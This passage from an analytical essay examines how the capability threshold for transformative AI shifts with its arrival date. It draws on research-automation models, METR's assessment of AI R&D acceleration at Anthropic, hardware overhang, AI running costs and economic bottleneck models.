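The model's threshold is set by E, which is uncertain but stays constant within any one simulated future. Kwa inferred E by assuming that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. With 1/v = 3, near the middle of his range, E is between one and 27 times the effective compute of the best AI at that time. In his model, software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together, so developers would reach E, where AI can do half the tasks, within about 15 months. Going from half to 99% takes another factor of nearly a million, or more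 than five years at the same rate. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

The other terms change with the date. In the model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then its growth gradually slows to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. The last factor, S^(−β), shrinks as researchers find software improvements, so a later start is harder only if they have found more of them by then.

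Kwa's numbers do not support the premise that automated research sustains itself. Automation in his model adds labour at most in proportion to S^v, so software progress could accelerate with fixed computing power and staff only if v × α exceeded β. In his ranges, v × α is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3. Software progress would therefore slow in every simulated future if laboratories stopped adding computers and staff.

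He chose cautious assumptions, though. In his model, AI never does quite all of the research and never gains superhuman research taste. The larger AI Futures model that he simplified allows for both. Most of his simulations still give 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, which he considers clearly transformative. In his view, a transformation doesn't need a self-sustaining loop if the supply of chips keeps growing.

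The threshold can also change when E is constant. Suppose a transformation requires software to improve twice as fast as researchers in 2026 could improve it without AI, and let α = 0.25 and 1/v = 3. The table applies Kwa's formulas to three hypothetical dates that differ in how fast research would go without AI.

| Conditions at the date | Speed of research without AI (2026 = 1) | Share of tasks AI must automate | Effective compute required |
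|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2026 | 1 | 94% | 3,400 × E |
| More computing power for experiments | 1.5 | 68% | 10 × E |
| Harder remaining ideas | 0.67 | 99% | 510,000 × E |

The effective compute required differs by a factor of about 50,000 between the second and third dates, although E is identical. The difference is so large because α is small, which means that extra labour adds little to research and a great deal more is needed to make up for harder ideas. In reality, computing power and the difficulty of ideas tend to rise together, so their effects on the threshold partly cancel out.

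E might also change over time, because the tasks that make up half of AI research in 2026 may not make up half of it in 2036. Laboratories could reorganise their work into pieces that suit AI, which would lower E, or researchers could take up new kinds of work that AI does badly, which would raise it. Kwa's model leaves out both possibilities.

### Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models lead 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic had put the share at under 1% for February. "Leads" includes work that people still supervise, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The 26% therefore doesn't measure Kwa's f, which counts only tasks that no longer take up researchers'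 time.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such an intern could save researchers a great deal of time without making progress much faster, since people still choose what to work on.

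METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

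Anthropic's published estimates had been below two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, lists them as at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR says its figure differs because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

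METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Another possible explanation is reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. However, METR's comparison period already includes the first reasoning models, so their introduction alone cannot explain a further speedup after October 2025.

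The twofold figure is still uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The index is also skewed towards tasks with clear answers, where AI may be improving faster than on real work. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He promised an analysis by Anthropic within weeks.

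Individual researchers report much bigger gains. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR regarded as very weak evidence. Measures of speed can overstate how much more value people produce. In a survey of how people use AI, METR (2026) pointed out that these measures count extra tasks that people take on only because AI does them quickly. Controlled trials can understate the gains. In a February update on its trials with software developers, METR (2026) warned that its estimate of the speedup was probably too low, because the data lacked the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most.

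Even if the employees were right that each researcher gained twelvefold, the overall pace of research could have only doubled. In Kwa's equation, with α = 0.25, 12 times as much labour makes research go 1.9 times as fast. This weakens the premise that automating AI research makes progress many times faster. At the same α, a tenfold acceleration would require 10,000 times as much labour, unless AI also improved research quality or made better use of the computers.

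Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the company already appears to have crossed it. The policy defines that threshold by the pace of progress, so whether a company has crossed it depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. METR acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration since then look larger than it should.

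One doubling of the pace cannot establish that AI progress will keep speeding itself up. AI may have taken over the easiest research tasks first, causing a single jump, and progress could then continue at the new rate or slow as ideas get harder. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports. So far, the evidence is of people working faster with AI assistance, while the argument for a fixed threshold is mainly about AI that can do the research without them.

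### The economy around the laboratory

The wider economy still affects a laboratory's research by supplying chips and money. Redwood Research's Greenblatt expects growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years, because factories cannot make enough chips or investors will not pay for them, and he already sees signs of shortages in memory chips. If AI research accelerated over a few months, a laboratory would have to rely on roughly the computers it already had, so the chip industry would have little effect during that time. But how many computers the laboratory had would depend on when the acceleration began.

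The premise that very capable systems would transform any world is easier to defend. In the earlier invented example, the effect was capability multiplied by the readiness of the world, and an effect of 100 counted as transformative. Suppose that AI with a capability of 20 can start a round of research that ends with a capability of 2,000. The final system's effect exceeds 100 whether readiness is 2, 4 or 0.1. The threshold is then 20 in all three worlds, because a capability of 20 is enough to start the research. Readiness would matter only if it were close to zero, for instance because governments had kept the systems entirely out of use.

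This reasoning works best if the gap between human-level and superhuman AI is short. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander measures the gap from when AI can handle 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it clearly outclasses the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives the gap a 25% chance of lasting less than a year and a 50% chance of lasting less than four. He expects human-level AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy, so he thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive before that spread is complete. But he also gives a 25% chance to a gap of ten years or more, which would leave human-level AI plenty of time to change the economy first.

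## Computing power at the date of arrival

The impact of human-level AI before superhuman AI overtook it would depend partly on how many copies people could run. A system as good as a skilled engineer would barely affect the world economy if computers could run only 50 copies, but could affect it enormously if they could run 50 million. The speed and cost of each copy matter too. All three depend on the hardware that exists when the system arrives, so the arrival date can change the capability threshold even if the rest of the world stays the same.

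### How many copies the hardware can run

*Counting AGIs* estimates the number of copies by dividing the available computing power by the amount each copy needs. Suppose a copy needs 1e16 FLOP per second, Cotra's estimate for a transformative model working at human speed. A cluster of 200,000 chips that each perform about 1e15 FLOP per second could then run 20,000 copies if fully used. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a cluster five years later would have about 98 times as much computing power and could run about two million copies of the same system.

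Both inputs are debatable. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips running AI models reach only 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which would cut the 20,000 copies to between 1,000 and 6,000. But capacity has recently grown faster than 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's grew about fourfold.

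The computing power needed per copy is much less certain. Astral Codex Ten quotes an example in which Davidson estimated that developers could run 100 million copies of an AGI on a tenth of the computers that had trained it. He assumed that, with 2020 algorithms, each copy would need 1e16 FLOP per second and training would take 1e32 FLOP over four months. The cluster of 200,000 chips performs only about 2e27 FLOP in four months, so it could train that system only if algorithms had become about 50,000 times as efficient. If running the system also took 50,000 times less computing power, the whole cluster could run a billion copies instead of 20,000, and a tenth of it could run Davidson's 100 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose estimate *Counting AGIs* reviews, thinks that better training algorithms often reduce the computing power needed to run a system, but not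 always.

Epoch AI based its estimate on the work that OpenAI's models could already do in 2025. The company could generate roughly 19 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day, and Epoch divided this by the number of tokens equivalent to a person's daily work. The median estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by Carlsmith's figure for the brain gives only about 100,000.

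Developers can also use the same hardware to run fewer copies faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that at the end of 2027, a leading company could use 6% of its computers to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed. Fifty million copies at human speed would do the same amount of thinking, but the faster copies would finish sooner if each step depended on the one before. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites an estimate by Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast.

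### Whether more copies can make up for weaker ones

If about two million copies are available instead of 20,000, each could be weaker without reducing the total effect. Let the total effect be q × N^a, where q is what one copy achieves alone, N is the number of copies, and a is 1 if they work independently and less than 1 if they duplicate work or wait for one another. With 98 times as many copies, each could achieve 1/98 as much alone if a = 1, about a tenth as much if a = 0.5, and about a third as much if a = 0.25.

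Extra copies help most when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. If one attempt at a problem succeeds 3% of the time, then 98 independent attempts produce at least one success about 95% of the time. If only one attempt in a million succeeds, 98 attempts almost always fail. If nobody can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, more attempts don't help even when one of them is right.

Davidson expected developers to use spare hardware in this way. He thought that if they had not trained AGI by about 2035, they would have enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing systems. They could let each system reason for longer, or generate many answers and keep the best. He estimated that this could bring AGI forward by about five years if training it required 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If c measures the ability of the trained model alone, the capability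 threshold falls as hardware accumulates, a clear case of causal dependence.

But more copies cannot make up for every lack of ability. Epoch AI notes that people can do many tasks that current AI cannot do with any amount of computing power. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that AI systems doing AI research would run on the same chips as the experiments they proposed, and those experiments already limit progress. A laboratory should therefore run no copies unless their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers. This conclusion is too strong if the copies can also write code and analyse results using only a small share of the chips. Even then, a million mediocre copies would be a poor substitute for one with excellent judgment in choosing experiments.

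### Thresholds that include a price

Some definitions make the cost of running AI part of the threshold, so AI that outperformed people at everything would not count if it cost too much. For an essay contest in 2023, Open Philanthropy defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) interpreted human cost as under $25 an hour and also required people to have deployed the systems at scale.

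A price limit makes the threshold depend directly on the date. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* put the cost of renting a chip that performs 1e14 FLOP per second at about $1 an hour. A system that needs 1e16 FLOP per second would require 100 of these chips and cost $100 an hour, so it would fail the $25 test. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the same system would pass five years later without being any more capable.

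Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 16% chance that AGI would cost less than $25 an hour by 2043, assuming developers already knew how to build it and make it learn faster than people. They estimated the brain's computation at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure. At Davidson's rental price, even the lower end would cost $1 million an hour, 40,000 times the $25 threshold. They expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more cost-efficient within 15 years. To reach $25 an hour, AGI would therefore have to use about 400 times less computation than the brain. With Carlsmith's figure, a system using as much computation as the brain would already cost only about $10 an hour, which is why Davidson left price out of his main measure of what AI can do.

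For work that AI can already do, the evidence supports the lower estimates. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 needs between about 3e12 and 2e14 FLOP per second to keep pace with a human programmer. But GPT-5 falls short of doing nearly all valuable tasks, and the ones it cannot do may require much more computation.

Prices for a fixed level of ability have also fallen. Aschenbrenner observed in 2024 that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4, released the year before, at roughly a tenth of the price. Comparisons like this usually use the price per token, which can fall much faster than the price of a finished task. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a system uses ten times as many to reason through a task, the task costs as much as before.

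Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would use 100,000 to a million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour. At $10 per million tokens, that costs $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. The estimate leaves out failed attempts and the cost of checking the work, so the real saving is smaller. Computing power can also become more expensive. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, which Epoch AI attributed mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Davidson had warned that heavy demand could push chip prices up, and that a system might be very expensive when it first became able to do a task.

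The faster the price of a task falls, the sooner a capable system meets a given price limit. Suppose the first AGI costs $1,000 an hour. If that price falls tenfold each year, it reaches $25 in about 1.6 years. If it falls only as fast as the price of computation, halving every two and a half years, it reaches $25 in about 13 years.

Whether an expensive AGI would be transformative depends on what people use it for. *Counting AGIs* argues that if developers could afford to run only a few copies, the world would at first be virtually unchanged. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that cost would hardly matter to someone who needed AI only once, to design a catastrophic weapon. An AI laboratory might likewise pay $1,000 an hour for a researcher better than any on its staff. A price limit makes sense if AI transforms the world by replacing workers on a large scale, but it sets the threshold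 too high if a few copies could transform it.

### Early arrival as evidence of fast takeoff

The arrival date is also connected to takeoff speed, or how quickly AI capabilities rise around human level. Davidson measured this as the time between his milestones of 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave probabilities for two possible median training requirements, assuming AGI arrives by 2100.

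| Length of takeoff | Median requirement of 1e36 FLOP | Median requirement of 1e31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 40% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 70% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 90% |

A lower compute requirement for full automation limits how large the gap between partial and full automation can be. When Davidson wrote his report, the largest training run had used about 3e24 FLOP, and he thought AI was far from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. The gap between 20% and 100% could therefore be at most about 11.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) if full automation required 1e36 FLOP, and at most about 6.5 if it required 1e31. Developers cross a smaller gap sooner if effective compute grows at the same rate.

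These probabilities depend on the training requirement, so they are relevant to the arrival date only if an early arrival is evidence that the requirement was low. The dependence would then be evidential rather than causal, because delaying AGI would not increase the computation needed to train it or widen the gap between partial and full automation.

AGI could also arrive early because effective compute grew faster than expected, as it has since 2020. This faster growth would also speed up takeoff. Crossing Davidson's 10,000-fold gap between 20% and 100% automation would take about four years at the growth rate measured since 2020, rather than seven at the rate he expected. An early arrival is therefore evidence of a fast takeoff even if the training requirement was not especially low.

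The number of copies has the opposite effect. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* that the more a system costs to train, the more copies of it developers can run with the same budget. If a system needs a tenth as much training as another but costs the same to run, its training budget pays for a tenth as many copies. Davidson noted that if AGI needed little computation to train, there might not be enough computing power at first to replace all the people whose work it could do.

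### Whether spare hardware makes a late arrival more abrupt

If the training requirement is fixed but AI arrives late for some other reason, such as a missing idea, hardware keeps improving in the meantime. Once somebody finds the idea, developers can run far more copies of the AI than they could have earlier. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls this a "hardware overhang" in an article of the same name. If the software is instead ready while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful systems remain rare.

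Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman argued in a talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that if hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will use almost all the computing power its developers can afford. They cannot run more copies until they get more hardware, so progress starts at roughly the pace of hardware improvement. If software is the main obstacle, AI comes later and developers can immediately run many copies or much faster ones. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition.

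This dependence is causal, because waiting increases the amount of hardware. It also explains how an early arrival can be evidence of a fast takeoff even though a delay would make takeoff faster. Suppose the training requirement is low, AGI could arrive in 2030, and takeoff would last a year. If AGI were delayed until 2035, the gap between partial and full automation would still be small, and developers would have more chips to cross it. Takeoff would therefore be faster, rather than slower as it might have been with a high requirement.

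Spare hardware is only one reason a late arrival might go with a fast takeoff. In Davidson's model, if the requirement for AGI is fixed, shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by about three years. If 20% automation is almost as hard to reach as full automation, developers get useful help from AI only near the end, so the small gap in difficulty both delays AGI and shortens takeoff.

The spare-hardware argument depends on chips continuing to improve and accumulate while AI progress stops. In the earlier example, capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, but most of that growth would have to come from buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has historically improved by only about 30% a year. If spending stayed the same, a new cluster five years later could run about 74,000 copies instead of two million. A pause in AI development might well hold spending down, since demand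 for advanced AI has driven much of the recent investment.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* treats a recent chip shortage as strong evidence that a pause would not lead to a sudden jump in capabilities. One commenter replied that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power, assuming three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last. The shortage is weak evidence of how many chips will exist three years later. But if computing power per dollar grows at Epoch AI's figure of 30% a year, a billion dollars would buy only about 2.2 times as much after the pause.

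Much of the world's hardware is outside the leading AI laboratories, though hardly any of it is idle. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Other companies used many of the rest for things like recommending videos or running less advanced models. A laboratory that suddenly built AGI could try to outbid them for those chips. But the share of hardware outside the leading laboratories may shrink. If Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20% of the world's AI computing power, and theirs keeps growing a third faster than the world total, they will have about 80% within five years.

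Even with plenty of spare hardware, developers might not catch up immediately after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a training run of 1e28 FLOP would go better if the developer had already completed one of 1e27 a year earlier. Developers also lose the revenue, talent and research help that more advanced systems would have brought. Progress might therefore resume at its old rate or recover only part of the lost ground. These objections apply mainly to training larger systems. If a missing idea held AI back, and a system that uses it takes little compute to train, developers could run many copies at once without first learning to manage larger training runs.

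Jeffrey Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* found no historical cases. AI Impacts doubts that history contains a close parallel to a pause in AI training, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence against the argument. Davidson's suggestion that developers would use spare hardware to strengthen weaker systems is a more direct objection. Doing so would bring AGI forward and spread some of the gains over the years before it arrived, leaving less unused potential for a sudden jump.

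Some people have used the spare-hardware argument to say that developers should advance AI quickly, so that the best systems always need most of the available hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people are too far from knowing how to make such systems safe. The spare-hardware argument could also support the weaker conclusion that a pause may help, but less than it first appears. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes this conclusion from the claim that a pause would do net harm.

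A pause's effect on the computing power available for training depends on what the pause restricts and how it ends. AI Impacts notes that hardware would not build up in the same way if a policy made computing power more expensive instead of limiting how much developers could use for training. If governments did limit training, raising the limit gradually would make it harder for developers to use several years of new hardware all at once.

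## The economy the system arrives in

Even with cheap hardware and millions of copies, AI would depend on the rest of the economy. AI systems could design factories much faster than construction crews could build them. With enough robots to build the factories and enough power stations to run them, the same systems could multiply output. Economists call robots and power stations complementary inputs to AI, because AI is worth more when there are more of them. Such inputs, which also include data and reorganised firms, take years to build up, so a system that barely affected the economy at one date could transform it later.

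### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose making a batch of goods takes 100 hours of work, and AI cannot speed up 30 of those hours because they are physical work and there are no robots to do it. If AI does the other 70 hours instantly, the same people can spend all their time on the remaining 30 and make 100/30, or about 3.3, times as much as before. Better AI cannot raise this ceiling, but if investment in robots cuts the 30 hours to five, the ceiling rises to 20 times the original output.

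If AI is fast but not infinitely fast,

output multiple = 1 / (b + (1 − b)/k)

- b is the share of the work that AI cannot speed up.
- k is how many times faster AI makes the rest.

Here "transformative" means raising output to ten times its old level. At the earlier date, b is 0.3 and no value of k is enough, so no level of purely cognitive ability would be transformative and the capability threshold, c*(t), has no finite value. At the later date, b is 0.05 and AI only has to make the rest of the work 19 times faster. The threshold is now finite because people built robots in the meantime, so this is a case of causal dependence.

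The change happens when b falls below 10%. AI has to make the remaining work 91 times faster if b is 9%, 19 times faster if it is 5%, and only 11 times faster if it is 1%. The arrival date therefore matters most while b is near 10%. Once most of the bottlenecks are gone, removing the rest hardly lowers the threshold.

### Weak links

Real economies are more flexible than this. A hospital short of nurses can partly compensate with better monitoring equipment. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the parts of a car. Between 0 and 1, a plentiful task can partly make up for a scarce one, but every task remains essential.

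Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the scarce tasks "weak links". They work out what happens if AI performs some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes:

output multiple = (1/b)^(σ/(1 − σ))

In this formula, b is the share of the economy's costs that goes to tasks AI doesn't do. At σ = 0.5, the ceilings are again 3.3 and 20, but Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which lowers them to about 1.7 and 3.6. Output could then rise tenfold only if b fell below half a percent. In one of their examples, AI takes over cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP, and GDP rises by only 18%.

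The formula leaves out what displaced workers and machines do next. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) allows them to move to the tasks that AI cannot do, which multiplies the result by a further 1/b. The table shows the results of both versions for the two dates.

| Assumption | Ceiling when 30% of work remains | Ceiling when 5% remains |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, nobody moves | 3.3 | 20 |
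| σ = 0.3, nobody moves | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| σ = 0.5, everyone moves | 11 | 400 |
| σ = 0.3, everyone moves | 5.6 | 72 |

The tenfold mark is within reach at both dates, at neither, or only at the later one, depending on the row. Which row applies may depend on how long people have had to adjust, since a displaced lawyer needs time to retrain as an electrician. The value of σ is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, but for substitution between capital and labour, which isn't quite the same as substitution between tasks. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys several growth models of advanced AI and finds their results "radically assumption-sensitive".

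Researchers also disagree about whether a one-off jump in output is enough. In the model of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), growth can accelerate tenfold only if AI and robots automate production completely, because otherwise long-run growth still depends on making people more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a large jump could produce explosive growth for a while even if a tenth of tasks were not automated. With σ = 0.5, their formula gives a 100-fold rise in output. Spread over ten years, that would be growth of about 58% a year, well above their 30% threshold for explosive growth, but over 40 years it would be only about 12% a year. The same system could therefore meet a growth definition in an economy that adopted it quickly but not in one that adopted it slowly.

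Savings matter as well, because they fund the hardware that AI workers run on. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if the hardware to replace one worker costs $15,000, an economy that saves at least 20% of its income could grow by more than 30% a year. By their formula, an economy that saves 15% would need the cost to fall to about $10,000 to grow that fast. They leave out the cost of robots and assume that AI can replace workers in general, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

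Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. If machines improve at their historical pace across American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model no longer describes a real economy when incomes become infinite.

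In the slower simulation, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether people must always do 3% of tasks or machines eventually do everything. If that is right, economists could not tell from decades of growth statistics whether the economy has a permanent bottleneck.

### Rules that reserve work for people

A law can create a bottleneck even when the technology is ready. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of rules that bar AI from courtrooms or hospitals without adequate human supervision. If such rules reserved 15% of all work for people, output could rise at most 6.7-fold under the simple formula, however capable the AI. Repealing enough of them would make a tenfold rise possible, and new rules could prevent it again, so regulation can raise or lower the threshold. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, leaves out rules that protect occupations such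 as lawyers and judges.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because governments would be giving up enormous wealth and perhaps military advantage. They compare AI with the machines of the industrial revolution. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers took both abroad anyway. Those bans were meant to keep the machines from foreigners, not to stop English manufacturers from using them, which weakens the comparison. A hospital that illegally replaced its doctors with AI would also have more trouble hiding it than a smuggler would have hiding machine parts.

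### Whether AI could remove the bottleneck itself

A sufficiently capable system might not have to wait for people to prepare the economy. It could design cheaper robots and plan the factories to make them. Davidson suggests in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that superhuman AI might also get past regulation by honestly convincing regulators that, for example, wider use would cure diseases.

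Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti. In their model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks, but real companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks, where improvements are worth most. He also proposes counting digital workers as a separate input that grows with investment, because slow growth in human labour is the main drag on the model's output. He admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than modelling them.

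If this reply is right, the threshold is finite even in the earlier economy. A system would qualify if it could start the work that eventually removes the bottleneck, much as in the argument that automating AI research would be enough. But that requires further assumptions.

One assumption is that no large part of the economy is permanently beyond AI and robots. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes the opposite, that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. It shows that people would keep some work, even with unlimited computing power, if at least one of those tasks could never be automated at any finite cost. This follows from the assumption, so it isn't evidence that such a task exists. Even if one did, output could still rise tenfold if the permanent bottleneck were small. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep looking after dementia patients at night and running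 kindergartens for decades. If such work made up 5% of the total, the simple ceiling on the rise in output would still be twentyfold.

The reply also works only if removing a bottleneck has no bottlenecks of its own. Suppose people would need 20 years to build the robots that cut b from 30% to 5%. AI can speed up the design work, but not the 30% of the effort that goes into digging mines, pouring foundations and testing machines. By the same arithmetic as before, the 20 years shrink to six at best. A capable enough system would therefore qualify as transformative in the earlier economy if the definition allows ten years for the effect, but no system would if it allows only two, as Cotra's strictest version does.

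### The moving comparison

The work itself also changes, as it has since most people farmed, so a fixed list of tasks like Davidson's gradually becomes outdated. Jones and Tonetti, whose work builds on task-based models by economists including Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, avoid this problem by describing tasks very broadly. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, and a satellite-guided tractor is a new way to do it. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. Yet American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Automating most tasks evidently did not have to speed up growth, though the measurement is shaky because Jones and Tonetti got their list of automated tasks by querying ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

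If genuinely new tasks appear, they can raise the threshold. Suppose the economy consists of 100 equally important tasks, and AI can do 95 of them almost instantly. The simple ceiling is then a 20-fold rise in output. If people add ten new tasks that AI cannot do, it is unable to do 15 of 110, and the ceiling falls to about sevenfold. A tenfold rise is now impossible unless AI learns some of the new tasks. Jones and Tonetti make the same point about their model, in which each additional essential task is another possible weak link. Treating new tasks as a drag on growth is odd, since people mostly take up new work because they want what it produces. Part of the apparent rise in the threshold may come from measuring output against a changed set of wants.

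AI itself creates some new tasks, because somebody has to check what it produces. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human verification is the ultimate weak link and would hold back growth even if AI did 99% of the work of carrying out tasks. With 1% of the work left to humans, the simple formula would still allow a 100-fold rise, but with σ = 0.3 and nobody moving between tasks, the limit would be about sevenfold. The human share might also grow beyond 1%, because the more AI produces, the more there is to check.

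Another approach ranks tasks by complexity. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes scenarios for AGI in which AI automates increasingly complex tasks. AGI arrives when AI can do the most complex task, if there is one. The threshold for full automation is then the complexity of that task, and new tasks don't raise it unless they are more complex.

The people AI competes with also get better. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human ability depends more on tools, including AI, than on biology. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. If "human-level" means as good as the best people with the tools of their day, every improvement in AI that those people can use may raise the standard.

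Once people add nothing to what AI can do alone, that standard rises only as AI itself improves. Until then, it also affects definitions based on impact. If an AI worker produces ten times as much as an unaided person, replacing unaided people with AI workers would raise output tenfold. But if people already produce five times as much with weaker AI tools, replacing them would only double output. Output reaches the same level in both cases, but the later system accounts for a much smaller part of the rise.

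### Diffusion or capability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" that the pace of AI's effects will depend on how quickly it spreads through the economy. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound, but only once people use it. Widespread use comes slowly after a better model is built, because companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn how to work with them, and organisations and laws have to change. In slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the timescale for transformative effects as "over decades".

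They do not base this on an expected slowdown in AI research, and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change the conclusion. In their view, even AI that improved its own design would not remove limits that lie outside the system. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. However, a system that improves its own design is different from one that designs robots or helps a firm reorganise. Their argument is more convincing for limits that somebody has to agree to remove, such as licensing rules, than for technical shortages.

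The opposing view is that AI able to replace a whole worker would need little reorganisation. Suppose ten clerks in an office each do five closely connected tasks, and AI can do four of them. Passing every case back and forth between clerk and AI might take as much time as the AI saved. The firm could redesign the work so that AI did four tasks on every case and two clerks did only the fifth. But Davidson observes that jobs are set up for one person who knows the full context, and that restructuring them for partial automation typically takes decades. AI that could do all five tasks could take over a clerk's job without this restructuring.

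The threshold in that office depends on when the system arrives. Before the redesign, only a system that can do all five tasks makes much difference, whereas afterwards one that can do four is enough. The capability needed to do a worker's whole job changes much less, which is why Cotra's virtual remote worker made a fairly stable benchmark. If AI reaches that level before firms have reorganised, its effects don't have to wait for them to do so, as electricity's did. If AI improves slowly, firms have time to reorganise and a weaker system may be transformative.

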